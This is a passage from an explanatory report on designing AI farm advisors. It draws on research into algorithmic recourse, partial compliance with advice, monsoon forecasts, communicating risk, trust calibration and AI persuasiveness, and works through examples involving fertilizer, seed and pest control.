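Machine-learning researchers have studied a closely related problem, mostly for loan decisions. A bank's model refuses an applicant, and she wants to know the least she would have to change for the bank to accept her. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed finding the smallest change in her data that would reverse the decision. That change could be one she can't make, such as being younger.

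Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, added a feasible set and gave the problem the name recourse. Let x be the applicant's data, a a set of changes to it, f the bank's model, and A(x) the changes that someone in her position could make. Then the task is to

minimise cost(a; x) over all a in A(x), subject to f(x + a) = +1,

where +1 means approval. In their example, a refused applicant could win approval by cutting her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, by cutting her credit cards from five to three, or by opening both a savings account and a retirement account.

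Recourse starts from a fixed goal and finds the way to reach it that takes the least money or effort, whereas the farmer's advisor starts from her budget and finds the largest gain. RiceAdvice can do both, since it accepts either a budget or a target yield. Recourse suits people who face a fixed threshold, such as a credit score or the eligibility rule for a benefit. Starting from a budget suits most farm decisions, where a little more fertilizer produces a little more maize.

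Ustun and colleagues' method can also prove that no feasible change would reverse a decision. It works for linear models, which add up weighted facts about a person, and took less than a tenth of a second in their experiments. An AI advisor should likewise be able to recognize when nothing a user can afford would do better than her current practice, and tell her so, because a standard tip would waste her money or effort.

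The weak point of the formula is the cost function, which the designer usually chooses without information about how hard the changes would be for the person concerned. Ustun and colleagues require only that making no change has zero cost and that larger changes have at least as high a cost as smaller ones. Their ready-made cost functions measure a change by how far it moves someone up or down the ranking of the population. By that measure, paying off $2,250 of debt is equally hard for two applicants with the same debt, even if one can pay it from a month's salary and the other would need years. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a system that tells an applicant with a high school diploma to get a master's degree to qualify for a loan.

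Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested whether people prefer changes that are small by these formulas. They recruited 362 employed people in Japan who were interested in a car loan, asked for details of their work and education, and told all of them that an AI system had rejected them. Each person then rated five plans for getting accepted. The researchers measured each plan's distance to acceptance by the number of changes and their total size.

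Distance had no relation to how acceptable people found a plan. They were most willing to act on the plans with the very smallest distance, and about equally willing to act on all the others. This may be partly because the researchers copied each plan from the profile of a real person who earned a third more than the participant. A plan could include a promotion, a doctorate or a period working abroad. When a plan already requires that much, one more change may hardly matter. The participants were also imagining a refusal and didn't have to carry anything out. Even so, the study doesn't support using distance as a stand-in for effort.

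One remedy is to ask people how hard different changes would be for them. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) presents PEAR, a method that estimates this from a handful of questions. It finds easier plans than methods that assume a given change is equally hard for everyone. PEAR wasn't tested with real applicants, and according to the paper, the whole field lacked such tests. In the 2025 study of user-centric metrics, a model of difficulty fitted to each of the 41 participants predicted their preferred plan with 84% accuracy.

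Another remedy is to infer from people's behaviour how hard a change is. *Follow the Herd* (2026) treats the changes that people in a given position most often make as the easiest. The advisor then doesn't have to question the user, but this method would mislead an advisor that serves poor users. If most farmers who switch to a new maize variety have savings, their choices don't show how hard the switch is for a farmer with none. A third possibility is to leave the judgement to the user. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, argues that effort is subjective and describes a tool that lets people alter their own details and see how the decision changes. He also points out that changes take time, which recourse methods usually ignore, and that this can put disadvantaged groups at a further disadvantage.

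Cost functions improved very little while the algorithms that depend on them multiplied. *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, 2026) found that nobody had seriously compared cost functions before. The best approach in its tests learns from judgements of which of two changes is harder, many of them made by a language model. This is cheaper than surveying people, but a language model's estimate of what is hard for a typical person doesn't show what is hard for the particular person being advised.

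An AI advisor has an advantage over a bank's software because it can ask the user what she can do. It should separate changes she can't make from changes she would rather avoid, which *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) calls hard and soft constraints. The advisor should remove any action that breaks a hard constraint. It can weigh a soft constraint against the action's benefits, because a farmer who dislikes borrowing from her brother-in-law might still do it to save her crop.

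Recourse methods also assume that the rule stays the same while people act on the advice. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) examines cases where applicants compete for limited places. If many of them follow the advice, the threshold rises, and some miss out despite following it fully. The paper proposes choosing who receives a recommendation and setting them a higher target, which takes more effort to reach. Similarly, if an advisor told every farmer in a district to plant onions, the price would fall when they all came to sell.

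### Users who follow only some of the advice

Even a feasible recommendation may not lead to action. Among studies of human advice, the World Health Organization's estimate is that long-term compliance with treatment for chronic illness can be as low as 50%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, ask how an algorithm should change its recommendations when it knows this. They write θ for the chance that the user follows the advice (the letter stood for an unknown fact in the value-of-information formula). Otherwise the user takes the baseline action, so

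what the user does = θ × the recommended action + (1 − θ) × the baseline action.

This can be read as a mixture of probabilities. With θ = 0.4, a farmer follows the advice four times in ten and otherwise does what she would have done without it.

For a single decision, the average gain from recommending an action is the gain from doing it times θ, the probability that the user follows the recommendation. If θ is the same for every action, it doesn't affect which recommendation is best. Suppose one action gains 100 and another gains 30. If users follow any advice 40% of the time, the two recommendations are worth 40 and 12. At 10%, they are worth 10 and 3, so the service is worth less but the first recommendation is still better.

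This changes if compliance depends on what the advisor recommends. Suppose 10% of users would follow the advice that gains 100, and 50% would follow the advice that gains 30:

0.10 × 100 = 10, and 0.50 × 30 = 15.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) proposes scoring actionable recommendations by whether a person follows the advice, multiplied by the benefit if she does. Advice to do what the user already does scores zero.

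Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that people are more likely to follow advice close to their current practice. They cite evidence from Alibaba warehouses, where an algorithm told packers which box to use for each order. When the company changed the recommended box for orders where packers were more than 50% likely to overrule it, non-compliance fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. This is useful evidence from a real workplace, though the packers were employees who already had all the boxes within reach.

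A low θ can also mean that users have information the advisor lacks. In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, merchants overrode a forecasting tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. But their changes raised profits on newer products, for which the tool had little data. When users reject a recommendation, a team should find out why before adjusting θ. If farmers ignore advice to plant early because their fields flood then, the estimated gain is wrong, and changing θ won't correct it.

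### Advice that depends on a later step

Compliance also matters when one step pays only if another follows. Suppose hybrid seed gains a farmer 100 if she top-dresses the crop later and loses her 40 if she doesn't, because the seed is expensive and needs the nitrogen. A cheaper variety gains 20 either way. If θ is the chance that she top-dresses, the hybrid is worth on average

100θ − 40(1 − θ) = 140θ − 40.

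This is more than 20 only when θ exceeds 60/140, or about 0.43. Between 0.29 and 0.43, recommending the hybrid is better for the farmer than giving no advice but worse than recommending the cheaper variety. Below 0.29, it is worse than giving no advice.

An advisor that assumes everyone will follow the whole plan recommends the hybrid to every farmer. If only a quarter of them top-dress, the farmers lose an average of 5 each, even though the recommendation would be correct if they all followed the plan and the advisor would get full marks on a test of agronomy.

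Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that such losses have no upper limit. For any level of compliance short of 100%, there is a case where the plan that would be best if followed fully does worse than no advice, by any amount you choose. In their example, the recommended plan puts the user in an unfamiliar situation where her old habit is the wrong response, much as hybrid seed does with a farmer who never top-dresses. With the values they plot, the plan is worse than no advice unless she follows it at least 95% of the time.

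Their simulations of more ordinary problems are a better guide to typical losses than extreme cases, which are easy to construct. In a problem about when to repair a machine, ignoring imperfect compliance lost up to 13% of the achievable return if the operator's habit was never to repair, and at most about 4% if the operator had more sensible habits. In a simplified drug-dosing problem, the loss was up to 6.5% if patients fell back on a low dose, 1% if they fell back on a medium dose and almost nothing if they fell back on a high one. So a team needs to know what users do when they ignore the advice as well as how often they ignore it.

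Teams can estimate θ by tracking the share of recommendations a person follows. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos, 2023) describes an algorithm that updates this share after each decision and adjusts its advice accordingly. The algorithm needs to know the baseline action in advance. A farmer top-dresses once a season, so an advisor would take many years to learn her personal θ this way and has to pool data from farmers in similar circumstances.

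When θ is uncertain, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the plan with the best worst case is the best plan for the lowest plausible θ. Suppose 18 of 30 similar farmers top-dressed last year. The estimate is 60%, with a 95% range from about 42% to 75%. The low end is just under the 43% needed for the hybrid to be the better recommendation, so a cautious advisor would recommend the cheaper variety. With 60 farmers out of 100, the range would run from about 50% to 69%, and the same advisor would recommend the hybrid. If the true share is 60%, recommending the cheaper variety gives up 24 on average, because the hybrid is worth 44 and the cheaper variety only 20. That caution makes more sense for farmers who would go hungry after losing 40 than for those who could absorb the loss.

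Asking each farmer whether she will top-dress is better than recommending the same variety to everyone. If 60% of farmers will top-dress and each can say correctly whether she will, the advisor recommends the hybrid to those who will and the cheaper variety to the rest, for an average of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. People overestimate what they will do, so the advisor should ask about means as well as intentions. "Will you have 1,500 shillings for urea six weeks after planting, and where will it come from?" is likely to get a more accurate answer than "Will you top-dress?"

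The model leaves out people who do something in between, such as the farmers at Bagré, who neither followed the recommended doses nor kept to their old practice. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) allows for this by giving every possible action a probability that depends on the advice and the situation. A farmer told to apply a certain volume of water might apply all of it, half, or none. The advisor then recommends whatever leads to the best result on average.

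If farmers usually apply 60% of the urea they are told to, an algorithm that accounts for this could recommend five bags so that they apply the three they need. The farmers who trusted the advisor most would then waste two bags, and the rest would have good reason to stop trusting it once they found out. A team can avoid this by allowing the algorithm to choose only among recommendations that would be good for someone who followed them exactly, which rules out the five bags but still allows the safe seed.

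Compliance may also depend on earlier advice. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) models patients using a treatment app. In the model, a patient's chance of following a recommendation depends on the treatment and on how engaged the patient is, and following one recommendation changes engagement for the next. In *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026), the chance that a worker takes a recommended break equals the worker's trust in the system, which chooses when and how often to recommend one.

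If farmers behave this way, an advisor could do well to start with something cheap and reliable, such as picking off larvae, and recommend expensive seed a season later. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet are wary of building such effects into the optimisation because the calculations soon become unmanageable and a wrong theory of why people comply would lead to wrong advice. For most teams, a fixed θ for each action, updated every season, is a sensible start.

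### Whether to mention the better option

All of these methods lead an advisor to recommend something other than the theoretically best action. The remaining dispute is whether the advisor should also tell the user about the better option that she can't carry out now.

There are practical reasons to leave out a spray that farmers can't buy. Some who hear about it may feel that the advice isn't for them and do nothing, and others may borrow from a moneylender to buy it. Each extra option also makes the phone call longer and the answer harder to remember. In Bean and colleagues' study of people using chatbots to judge medical symptoms, users often missed the right suggestion among the wrong ones.

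However, the advisor's idea of what is feasible may be wrong or out of date. The armyworm farmer, for example, might never have mentioned the money her neighbour owed her if she had heard only about hand-picking. A better option can also be worth saving for, or someone else may be willing to pay for it. A patient who hears only about the cheap drug can't ask a relative, a charity or the clinic for help getting the better one.

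In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) make a more general objection to recourse, arguing that giving people only feasible, actionable explanations has ethical downsides and can lead to what they call explanation hacking. If a bank tells an applicant only to pay off $2,250, she knows what to do but may never learn that the model also counted her age against her. Wachter and colleagues listed three purposes of an explanation, which were to understand a decision, to contest it and to change the next one, and an explanation limited to feasible changes serves only the last.

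The objection applies to farm advice when the organisation that provides the advisor is also responsible for the constraint. If a ministry's chatbot never mentions that the ministry's own depots lack fertilizer, farmers get sensible second-best plans but no reason to complain. The same goes for a lender whose advisor recommends only what its own loans can buy. The objection is weaker when an independent service recommends a spray, because the farmer has no decision to contest and mainly wants to save her maize.

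Measurement could settle part of the disagreement. Suppose the advisor recommends picking larvae off the whole field and adds a sentence about spraying the worst rows. With the figures from the armyworm example, each farmer who then finds the money gains an extra 600 shillings, and each one who is put off and does nothing loses 1,200. The sentence raises the average gain if the farmers who find the money outnumber those who give up by more than two to one. A team can add the sentence to a random half of its replies and count how many farmers find the money and how many give up, though it should count those who went into debt for the spray separately.

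There is little reason to hide a better option from a user who asks about it, even if she can't afford it, or to let her think the affordable plan is the best one. A good default is to start with the best action she can take, then mention the better one in a single sentence, with its price and the last day it would help. For a farmer with 200 shillings, the reply could be: "Start picking the larvae off today. If you can find 600 shillings by Saturday, spraying the worst rows would save more of the crop." The advisor can leave out the second sentence if the deadline has passed and the option won't come up again, because she couldn't act on it.

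## Timing, uncertainty and trust

A farmer has fewer options as the season goes on. Before planting, she can change her crop, rent another field or look for work in town. Once she has planted, she can mostly change only how she looks after the crop.

Early, rough advice can be worth more than accurate advice that comes late. Suppose cotton earns a farmer 100 if the rains come early and 20 if they come late, while millet earns 50 either way, and she thinks early and late rains are equally likely. Without a forecast, she plants cotton and averages 60. A forecast that is right 73% of the time raises her average to 64 if she gets it before buying seed. One that is right 95% of the time would raise it to 73 if it came at the same point, but it adds nothing to her earnings if it arrives after she has sown.

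### One forecast, opposite decisions

Indian farmers commit much of their land and money before they know when the monsoon will start. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) estimate that a monsoon three weeks late cuts rice yields by 2 to 3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2 to 8.6%. The official forecast covers Kerala, at the country's southern tip, and the date there has almost no relation to when the rains start elsewhere. Jina notes in the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* that once it is raining, it can be too late to change crops, plant more land or skip the season.

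The researchers offered farmers in 100 randomly chosen villages a German climate institute's forecast for the state of Telangana, issued about 40 days before the rains. Farmers in another 50 villages could get insurance against a late monsoon, and 100 villages formed the control group. ICRISAT, a crop research institute that farmers in the area know well, helped deliver the forecast.

Interviewers asked each farmer when she expected the monsoon. They then gave her the forecast dates and told her that the forecast had been within a week of the true date in 37 of the past 50 years. That year's forecast was for an average monsoon with a dry spell after the first rain, and it proved correct. In the end, farmers' beliefs about when the monsoon would arrive were 26% closer to the true date in the forecast villages than in the control villages.

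An average monsoon was bad news for farmers who had expected an early one and good news for those who had expected a late one. The researchers had planned to compare thirds of the sample, divided by when farmers had expected the monsoon. The table uses the detailed figures from *The value of forecasts* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper. Each figure is the difference from control farmers with similar expectations.

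| What the farmer had expected | Land cultivated | Farm spending | Investment index (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early monsoon | −22% | −10%, not significant | −0.08, not significant |
| Roughly average monsoon | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Late monsoon | +21%, borderline | +31% | +0.31 |

Farmers who had expected late rain were also a third more likely to plant cash crops. The average effect on land across all farmers would be close to zero, and an evaluator who looked only at that figure could conclude that farmers had ignored the forecast. A standard message urging farmers to invest more would have misled those who were already too optimistic. The insurance had that drawback, because it led farmers who expected an early or average monsoon to invest more, but those who expected a late one didn't respond.

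The evidence that farmers ended up better off is weaker. Food consumption per person rose by 7% and an index of overall welfare by 0.06 standard deviations, both barely significant by the usual threshold. Farm profits fell by about $400 among farmers who had expected early rain, a borderline result, and didn't rise among those who had expected late rain. July floods hit more than half of the sample and did the most damage to farmers who had planted more valuable crops. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* reports that, among farmers the floods missed, profits rose by about $493 for those who had expected late rain and fell by $341 for those who had expected early rain. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and the estimates are imprecise.

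### AI forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted local monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built the forecasts, starting with open AI weather models. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) had compared these models on how well they predicted the local start of the rains.

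Many forecasters compare their predictions with the usual start date of the rains in the area. This makes a forecast look more useful than it is, because farmers can see whether it has rained. In one region, based on the historical record, the rains have a 9% chance of starting in the week after June 26. If they haven't started by June 26, that chance rises to 42%, and a farmer who has seen no rain already expects them soon. Aitken and colleagues built a statistical model of these changing expectations and set a rule against sending any forecast that doesn't outperform it. At longer lead times, the AI models failed this test. A blend of two AI models and the statistical one passed it up to four weeks ahead, though its advantage was largest in the final week.

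Any advisor that is less accurate than what its users already know harms those who take its advice at face value.

Farmers received probabilities instead of instructions. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the first rain will stop and kill a newly sown crop, and that sowing now gains a farmer 100 if the rain continues. A farmer with a pump would lose 50 if the rain stopped, so sowing gains her 55 on average (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50). A farmer without one would lose 300, so sowing loses him 20 on average. Aitken and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated probability serves such a mixed group better than any single message derived from it. A probability is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. They assume that the forecaster can't see each farmer's circumstances. A chatbot can ask whether a farmer has a pump, so it could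 give the probability and then explain what it means for that farmer.

It isn't yet clear how much effect the messages had. Asia Insurance Post's *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (2025) reports that in phone surveys in two states, 31 to 52% of farmers said they had adjusted their planting decisions. The surveys had no control group, and farmers adjust their planting every year. *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, a registry entry from Precision Development (PxD), describes a randomized comparison in Odisha, where 1,007 farmers lived in areas that got voice calls as well as texts and 1,051 in areas that got only texts. Both groups received the forecast, so the comparison can measure the effect of adding calls but not the effect of the forecast. PxD has completed the study but hasn't posted results. Meanwhile, the government planned to build AI forecasts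 into a national system for the 2026 season, according to Agritimes' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing*.

### Telling farmers how much returns vary

A farmer deciding whether to buy fertilizer also needs to know how much she could lose, but most advice gives only an average return. In a trial with 792 households in 99 villages of northern Nigeria, Maertens, Oyinbo and colleagues (*Sustainable maize intensification through site-specific nutrient management advice*, 2023) tested whether telling farmers how much returns could vary would change what they do.

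In a third of the villages, farmers received the standard fertilizer recommendation. In another third, extension agents used an app called Nutrient Expert to work out a recommendation for each farmer's main maize plot, with the expected return at the current maize price. In the final third, agents gave the same kind of advice and also showed the return at low, medium and high maize prices, based on nine years of local records. The low price was the 25th percentile, so prices had been lower a quarter of the time. The agents visited before planting in 2017 and again in 2018.

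| Difference from the standard recommendation after two years | Plot-specific advice | Plot-specific advice with the spread of returns |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen (kg per hectare) | +1, not significant | +11 (18%) |
| Maize yield (kg per hectare) | +173 (8%) | +380 (18%) |
| Net revenue per hectare | +4%, not significant | +14% |
| Farmers following at least three of four good practices | +22 points | +34 points |

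Fertilizer use rose significantly only among farmers who saw the spread of returns. A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, but the gap is large. VoxDev's *Customised information improves agricultural extension uptake in Nigeria* (2022), an article by members of the team, also reports that gains in yield and revenue were significantly larger for farmers who saw the spread.

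Farmers invested more after seeing how low their returns could be, and the researchers offer two explanations. Admitting the risk may have made the advice more credible, or it may have prepared farmers for a poor year so that they didn't give up when one came. The increase in fertilizer appeared only in the second year, which fits better with farmers avoiding disappointment than with an immediate gain in credibility. The first-year estimate is imprecise, though, so there could have been a modest effect that year. The agents also had more to discuss with these farmers, and the trial can't separate the effect of the content from that of the extra attention.

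The farmers could act on the advice, since 97% of them used fertilizer before the trial. Telling them the spread of returns raised nitrogen use by about 8 kg per hectare near the bottom of the range of fertilizer use and about 16 kg near the top. The increase was therefore smallest among the farmers who probably had the least money. Average use stayed far below the recommendation.

Plot-specific advice without the spread raised yields somewhat, but the increase isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The increase seems to have come from practices such as placing fertilizer beside each plant and splitting it into several doses. Those tips were the same for every plot, so an extension service could have given them without the app. Maertens and colleagues estimate that adapting such an app to a new region costs at least $1 million.

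### The same idea in a chatbot

A trial now under way in northern Nigeria tests whether an AI advisor can explain risk to farmers. Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo (2026) registered the trial, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, in June 2026. It includes 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 villages, all of which can use a chatbot on the messaging app Telegram in the local language or English. In 60 villages, the chatbot gives recommendations, rainfall forecasts and returns as single figures. In the other 180, it also explains how harvests and prices vary and gives returns for different scenarios. Farmers in 60 of those 180 villages also watch a short video about risk. Farmers in another 60 play a game with real payoffs in which they invest in fertilizer, see what they earn, and learn to ask the chatbot how likely each return is.

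The researchers will measure fertilizer investment, trust in the advice, yields and profit margins. The trial runs until the end of 2027 and has no results yet. Because every village has the chatbot, the trial can show how an AI advisor should talk about risk but not whether having one helps. The registered intervention lasted only two weeks, from June 1 to 15, whereas agents in the earlier trial advised farmers in April and May of two successive years. If farmers had already bought their fertilizer by June, or if the effect again takes two seasons to appear, the researchers could find little effect in the first harvest even if the idea is sound.

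### Freedom to choose

Giving farmers probabilities leaves the decision to them. One part of a trial in the Mexican state of Tlaxcala also let farmers decide. *Autonomy and Specificity in Agricultural Technology Adoption* (Corral, Giné and colleagues, 2020) reports on the trial, which included 678 maize farmers. Most already used fertilizer, but in the wrong mix. On average, they applied 77% more urea than the soil tests recommended and only 28% of the recommended potassium chloride.

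All the farmers except the control group received soil-based recommendations and visits from an extension company. Three of the four treated groups also received a grant of 2,000 pesos, about $150, to spend at a local dealer. Some of these farmers got recommendations for their own plot, and others got recommendations based on an average for the area. Some could buy only the recommended inputs, while others could buy anything the dealer sold.

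Plot-level detail didn't raise adoption or change yields or profits, even though most of the variation in soil nutrients was between plots in the same area. The comparison is slightly unfair to the detailed advice, which cost more to follow. For example, if one plot lacks 20 kg of phosphorus and its neighbour has 20 kg too much, the area average recommends none for either, while the plot-level advice tells one farmer to buy 20 kg.

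According to J-PAL's *Encouraging Technology Adoption in Agriculture through Recommendations and In-Kind Transfers*, farmers without a grant adopted about 2.3 of nine recommended practices, and those with one adopted roughly twice as many. At first, farmers who could spend it freely followed the advice as often as those who would lose the grant if they didn't follow it.

Two years later, the farmers who had chosen freely were using more of the new practices than those with the restricted grant, by 0.55 standard deviations. They were also more likely to remember the recommendations and to trust the organisations behind them. Corral and colleagues suggest that having a choice made the farmers pay more attention. This is a single trial, and it found no clear gain in profit, so lasting adoption doesn't prove that the practices were profitable. But it gives designers a reason to offer options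 even when one looks best, since users who are steered to a single purchase may make it without keeping up the practice.

### Trust that suits the advisor's accuracy

People trust an advisor appropriately if they follow its advice more often when that advice is more likely to be right, and if they need better evidence before taking a step that could ruin them. This is a separate question from how much they trust it. More trust has looked like a good thing so far because the forecast was accurate and the advice was mostly sound.

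*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in which 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group. Giving the model personal details, such as answers to questionnaires about the problem, raised the share among those who had discussed a problem from 73.6% to 77.7%.

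People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. More than 60% followed suggestions that the researchers' automatic graders rated as high-stakes, and 62% of those with very severe problems did so. Yet after two to three weeks, the people who had discussed a problem felt no better than those who had discussed hobbies.

This doesn't prove that people trusted GPT-4o too much. The model produced hardly any harmful replies and a filter removed those, so following the advice was mostly safe. To find out whether people can tell good advice from bad, researchers would need to vary its quality. The answers are also self-reported, and the high rate in the hobby group suggests that many people say yes when asked whether they took a suggestion. The 75% figure isn't comparable with the 2-point effect of texts about lime, because it includes people who would have done the same thing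 anyway and because many of the suggestions probably cost nothing.

Research on persuasion gives stronger evidence of a mismatch. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. On political issues, champion debaters moved people's views 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence.

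AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters, who had been coached by then. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People could also barely notice errors, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

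A longer answer with more facts may therefore win an advisor more agreement without being more correct. The effect is probably smaller where acting costs money. Changing an opinion is free and the donors already had the pound, but extra detail in the texts about lime didn't clearly raise purchases. The effect on opinions also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again months later, and the effect on giving disappeared.

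*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot is trying to persuade them makes it less persuasive, in a study where more than 95% of the chatbot's claims passed an accuracy check. So a warning can also reduce the influence of accurate information. It lowers trust overall, but users need a way to tell which answers to trust.

### When higher compliance is a bad sign

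Let q be the share of an advisor's recommendations that are right. Following a right one gains the user G, and following a wrong one loses her L. If a share r of users follow the right recommendations and a share w follow the wrong ones, the average result is

q × r × G − (1 − q) × w × L.

Suppose a recommendation is right with probability q = 0.8, and a user gains G = 100 by following a right one and loses L = 150 by following a wrong one. If users follow half of the right recommendations and half of the wrong ones, they gain 25 per recommendation on average. If a more persuasive version of the advisor raises both rates to 75%, they gain 37.5. Another version helps users recognise weak advice, so they follow 60% of the right recommendations and 10% of the wrong ones. They then gain 45, although total compliance is 50%. A team that chose between the two new versions on compliance would pick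 the more persuasive one, which benefits users less.

Suppose a user gains 100 by following a correct recommendation and loses 150 by following a wrong one. If only 55% of recommendations are correct, each one loses 12.5 on average when followed, so raising compliance makes users poorer. Following the advice blindly is worthwhile only if it is right more than 60% of the time. In general, the threshold is L / (G + L), where G is the gain from following correct advice and L is the loss from following wrong advice.

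A team should therefore worry when compliance rises after a change in tone or length that didn't improve accuracy. It should also worry when users stop overruling the advisor on matters they know better. Retail merchants, for example, raised profits by changing forecasts for newer products. Other bad signs are users following expensive, irreversible advice as readily as cheap advice, and users selling an animal or borrowing at high interest to follow advice they can't afford.

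A team can use past recommendations to check whether farmers distinguish good advice from bad, so it doesn't have to give anyone bad advice on purpose. Agronomists can review a random sample, with the context the advisor had, and the team can then compare how often farmers followed the right and the wrong recommendations. If the two rates are the same, farmers aren't distinguishing between them, and the team should improve the advisor's accuracy before trying to make it more persuasive.

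### When to send advice

For each recommendation, the team should find the date when farmers commit the money or land and subtract the time they need to find the cash and fetch the product. If farmers sow in mid-June and need three weeks to arrange a purchase, advice about seed has to arrive before the last week of May. Sending it shortly after harvest, when farmers have money to set aside, may be better still. The team can send it again near the deadline as a reminder.

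Forecasts improve as the date approaches, so a team can send farmers a rough one before they choose a crop and a better one before they decide when to sow. The team should say plainly in the later message if the outlook has changed.

### How to describe a bad year

The advisor should state the possible loss in money and how often it happens, so that a farmer can compare it with her savings. A warning that "returns may vary" doesn't let her do this. For the bag of urea priced at 1,500 shillings in the earlier example, the advisor could say: "On average, the extra maize is worth 3,600 shillings. In about one year in four it is worth less than 2,000. If the rains fail, you could lose the whole 1,500." The one-in-four figure is invented, and a real one should come from local prices and harvests. The Nigerian agents showed only the risk from prices, but rain can matter more.

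The advisor can then ask the farmer whether she could manage if she lost that amount. If she couldn't, it should recommend something cheaper. Aitken and colleagues warn that people's understanding of probabilities depends on the wording, so the team should read drafts to a few dozen farmers and ask each what she would do.

### When to suggest a small test plot

A test plot makes sense when the farmer is unsure how a practice will do in her own field and can try it on a small part of it. Suppose a new fertilizer has a 30% chance of gaining her 100 on an acre and a 70% chance of losing her 60. Using it on the whole acre loses 12 on average, while trying it on a tenth of the acre loses 1.2. If it works, she can use it on the whole acre from the next year on, and a 30% chance of gaining 100 a year is worth 30 a year on average. The test is therefore worthwhile if she can see the result clearly.

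She should leave a similar strip untreated beside the test plot, so that she doesn't mistake the effect of good rain for the effect of the fertilizer. One season can still mislead her, so she may need a second. A small test is little use for controlling a pest that spreads from untreated rows, or for deciding when to sow, because next year's weather will be different. She can only run the test if the dealer sells small quantities.

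### When to say the advisor doesn't know

The threshold L / (G + L) also applies here. If advice to spray gains 100 when it is right and loses 150 when it is wrong, the advisor should be more than 60% sure before recommending it. Picking off larvae might lose only 10 in wasted time, so for the same gain it is worth recommending at 10%. With a single cut-off for every answer, the advisor would either hold back useful advice that carries little risk or recommend risky actions too readily.

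The rule works only if the advisor's confidence matches how often it is right. One of the AI weather models in the monsoon project was overconfident until the researchers corrected its probabilities against past seasons. A team can do the same for a chatbot by collecting a few hundred answers that experts have checked, grouping them by the model's stated confidence, and counting how many in each group were right.

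An advisor that isn't sure enough should also tell the farmer what would settle the question and what she can safely do in the meantime: "I can't tell from this photo whether it is armyworm or stem borer. Please send a photo of the inside of the leaf funnel. Until then, don't buy a spray, but pick off any larvae you can see."

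## Pairing advice with credit, inputs and buyers

Sometimes a farmer can afford neither the recommended action nor any smaller version of it. An advisor then has four options, which it should try in roughly this order:

1. Recommend something free or very cheap, such as picking larvae off the worst rows.
2. Connect the farmer to what she lacks, such as a loan, a shop with the product in stock, a buyer for her crop, or a benefit she is entitled to.
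3. Hand her over to a person, with notes on the conversation so far, if someone has to negotiate with a landlord, a lender or a government office.
4. Tell her plainly that advice won't help this season, and why.

Connecting a farmer to a lender, supplier or buyer is useful only if the help arrives in time and leaves her better off after its cost. If the armyworm farmer borrowed 600 shillings at 15% for the season to spray her worst rows, interest would reduce her average gain only from 1,800 shillings to 1,710. But if the lender took two weeks to approve the loan, the spray might no longer work. And if drought killed the maize after she had borrowed, she would owe 690 shillings with nothing to sell. An advisor that offers a loan should say when the money would arrive and what the farmer would owe after a failed harvest.

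### Price information with nowhere else to sell

Mitra, Mookherjee and colleagues (2018), in *Asymmetric Information and Middleman Margins*, tested whether telling potato farmers in the Indian state of West Bengal the market price of their crop helps them sell it for more.

The farmers sold more than 90% of their marketed potatoes to traders in their own village, who resold them at wholesale markets about 8 km away. Farmers received 44 to 46% of the wholesale price and didn't know what that price was. When interviewers asked about the market price, farmers gave an average of 2.57 rupees per kilogram, while the traders were reselling at 4.82. Farmers sold less than 2% of their potatoes directly at the wholesale markets, where buyers told the researchers that small trades weren't worth their time.

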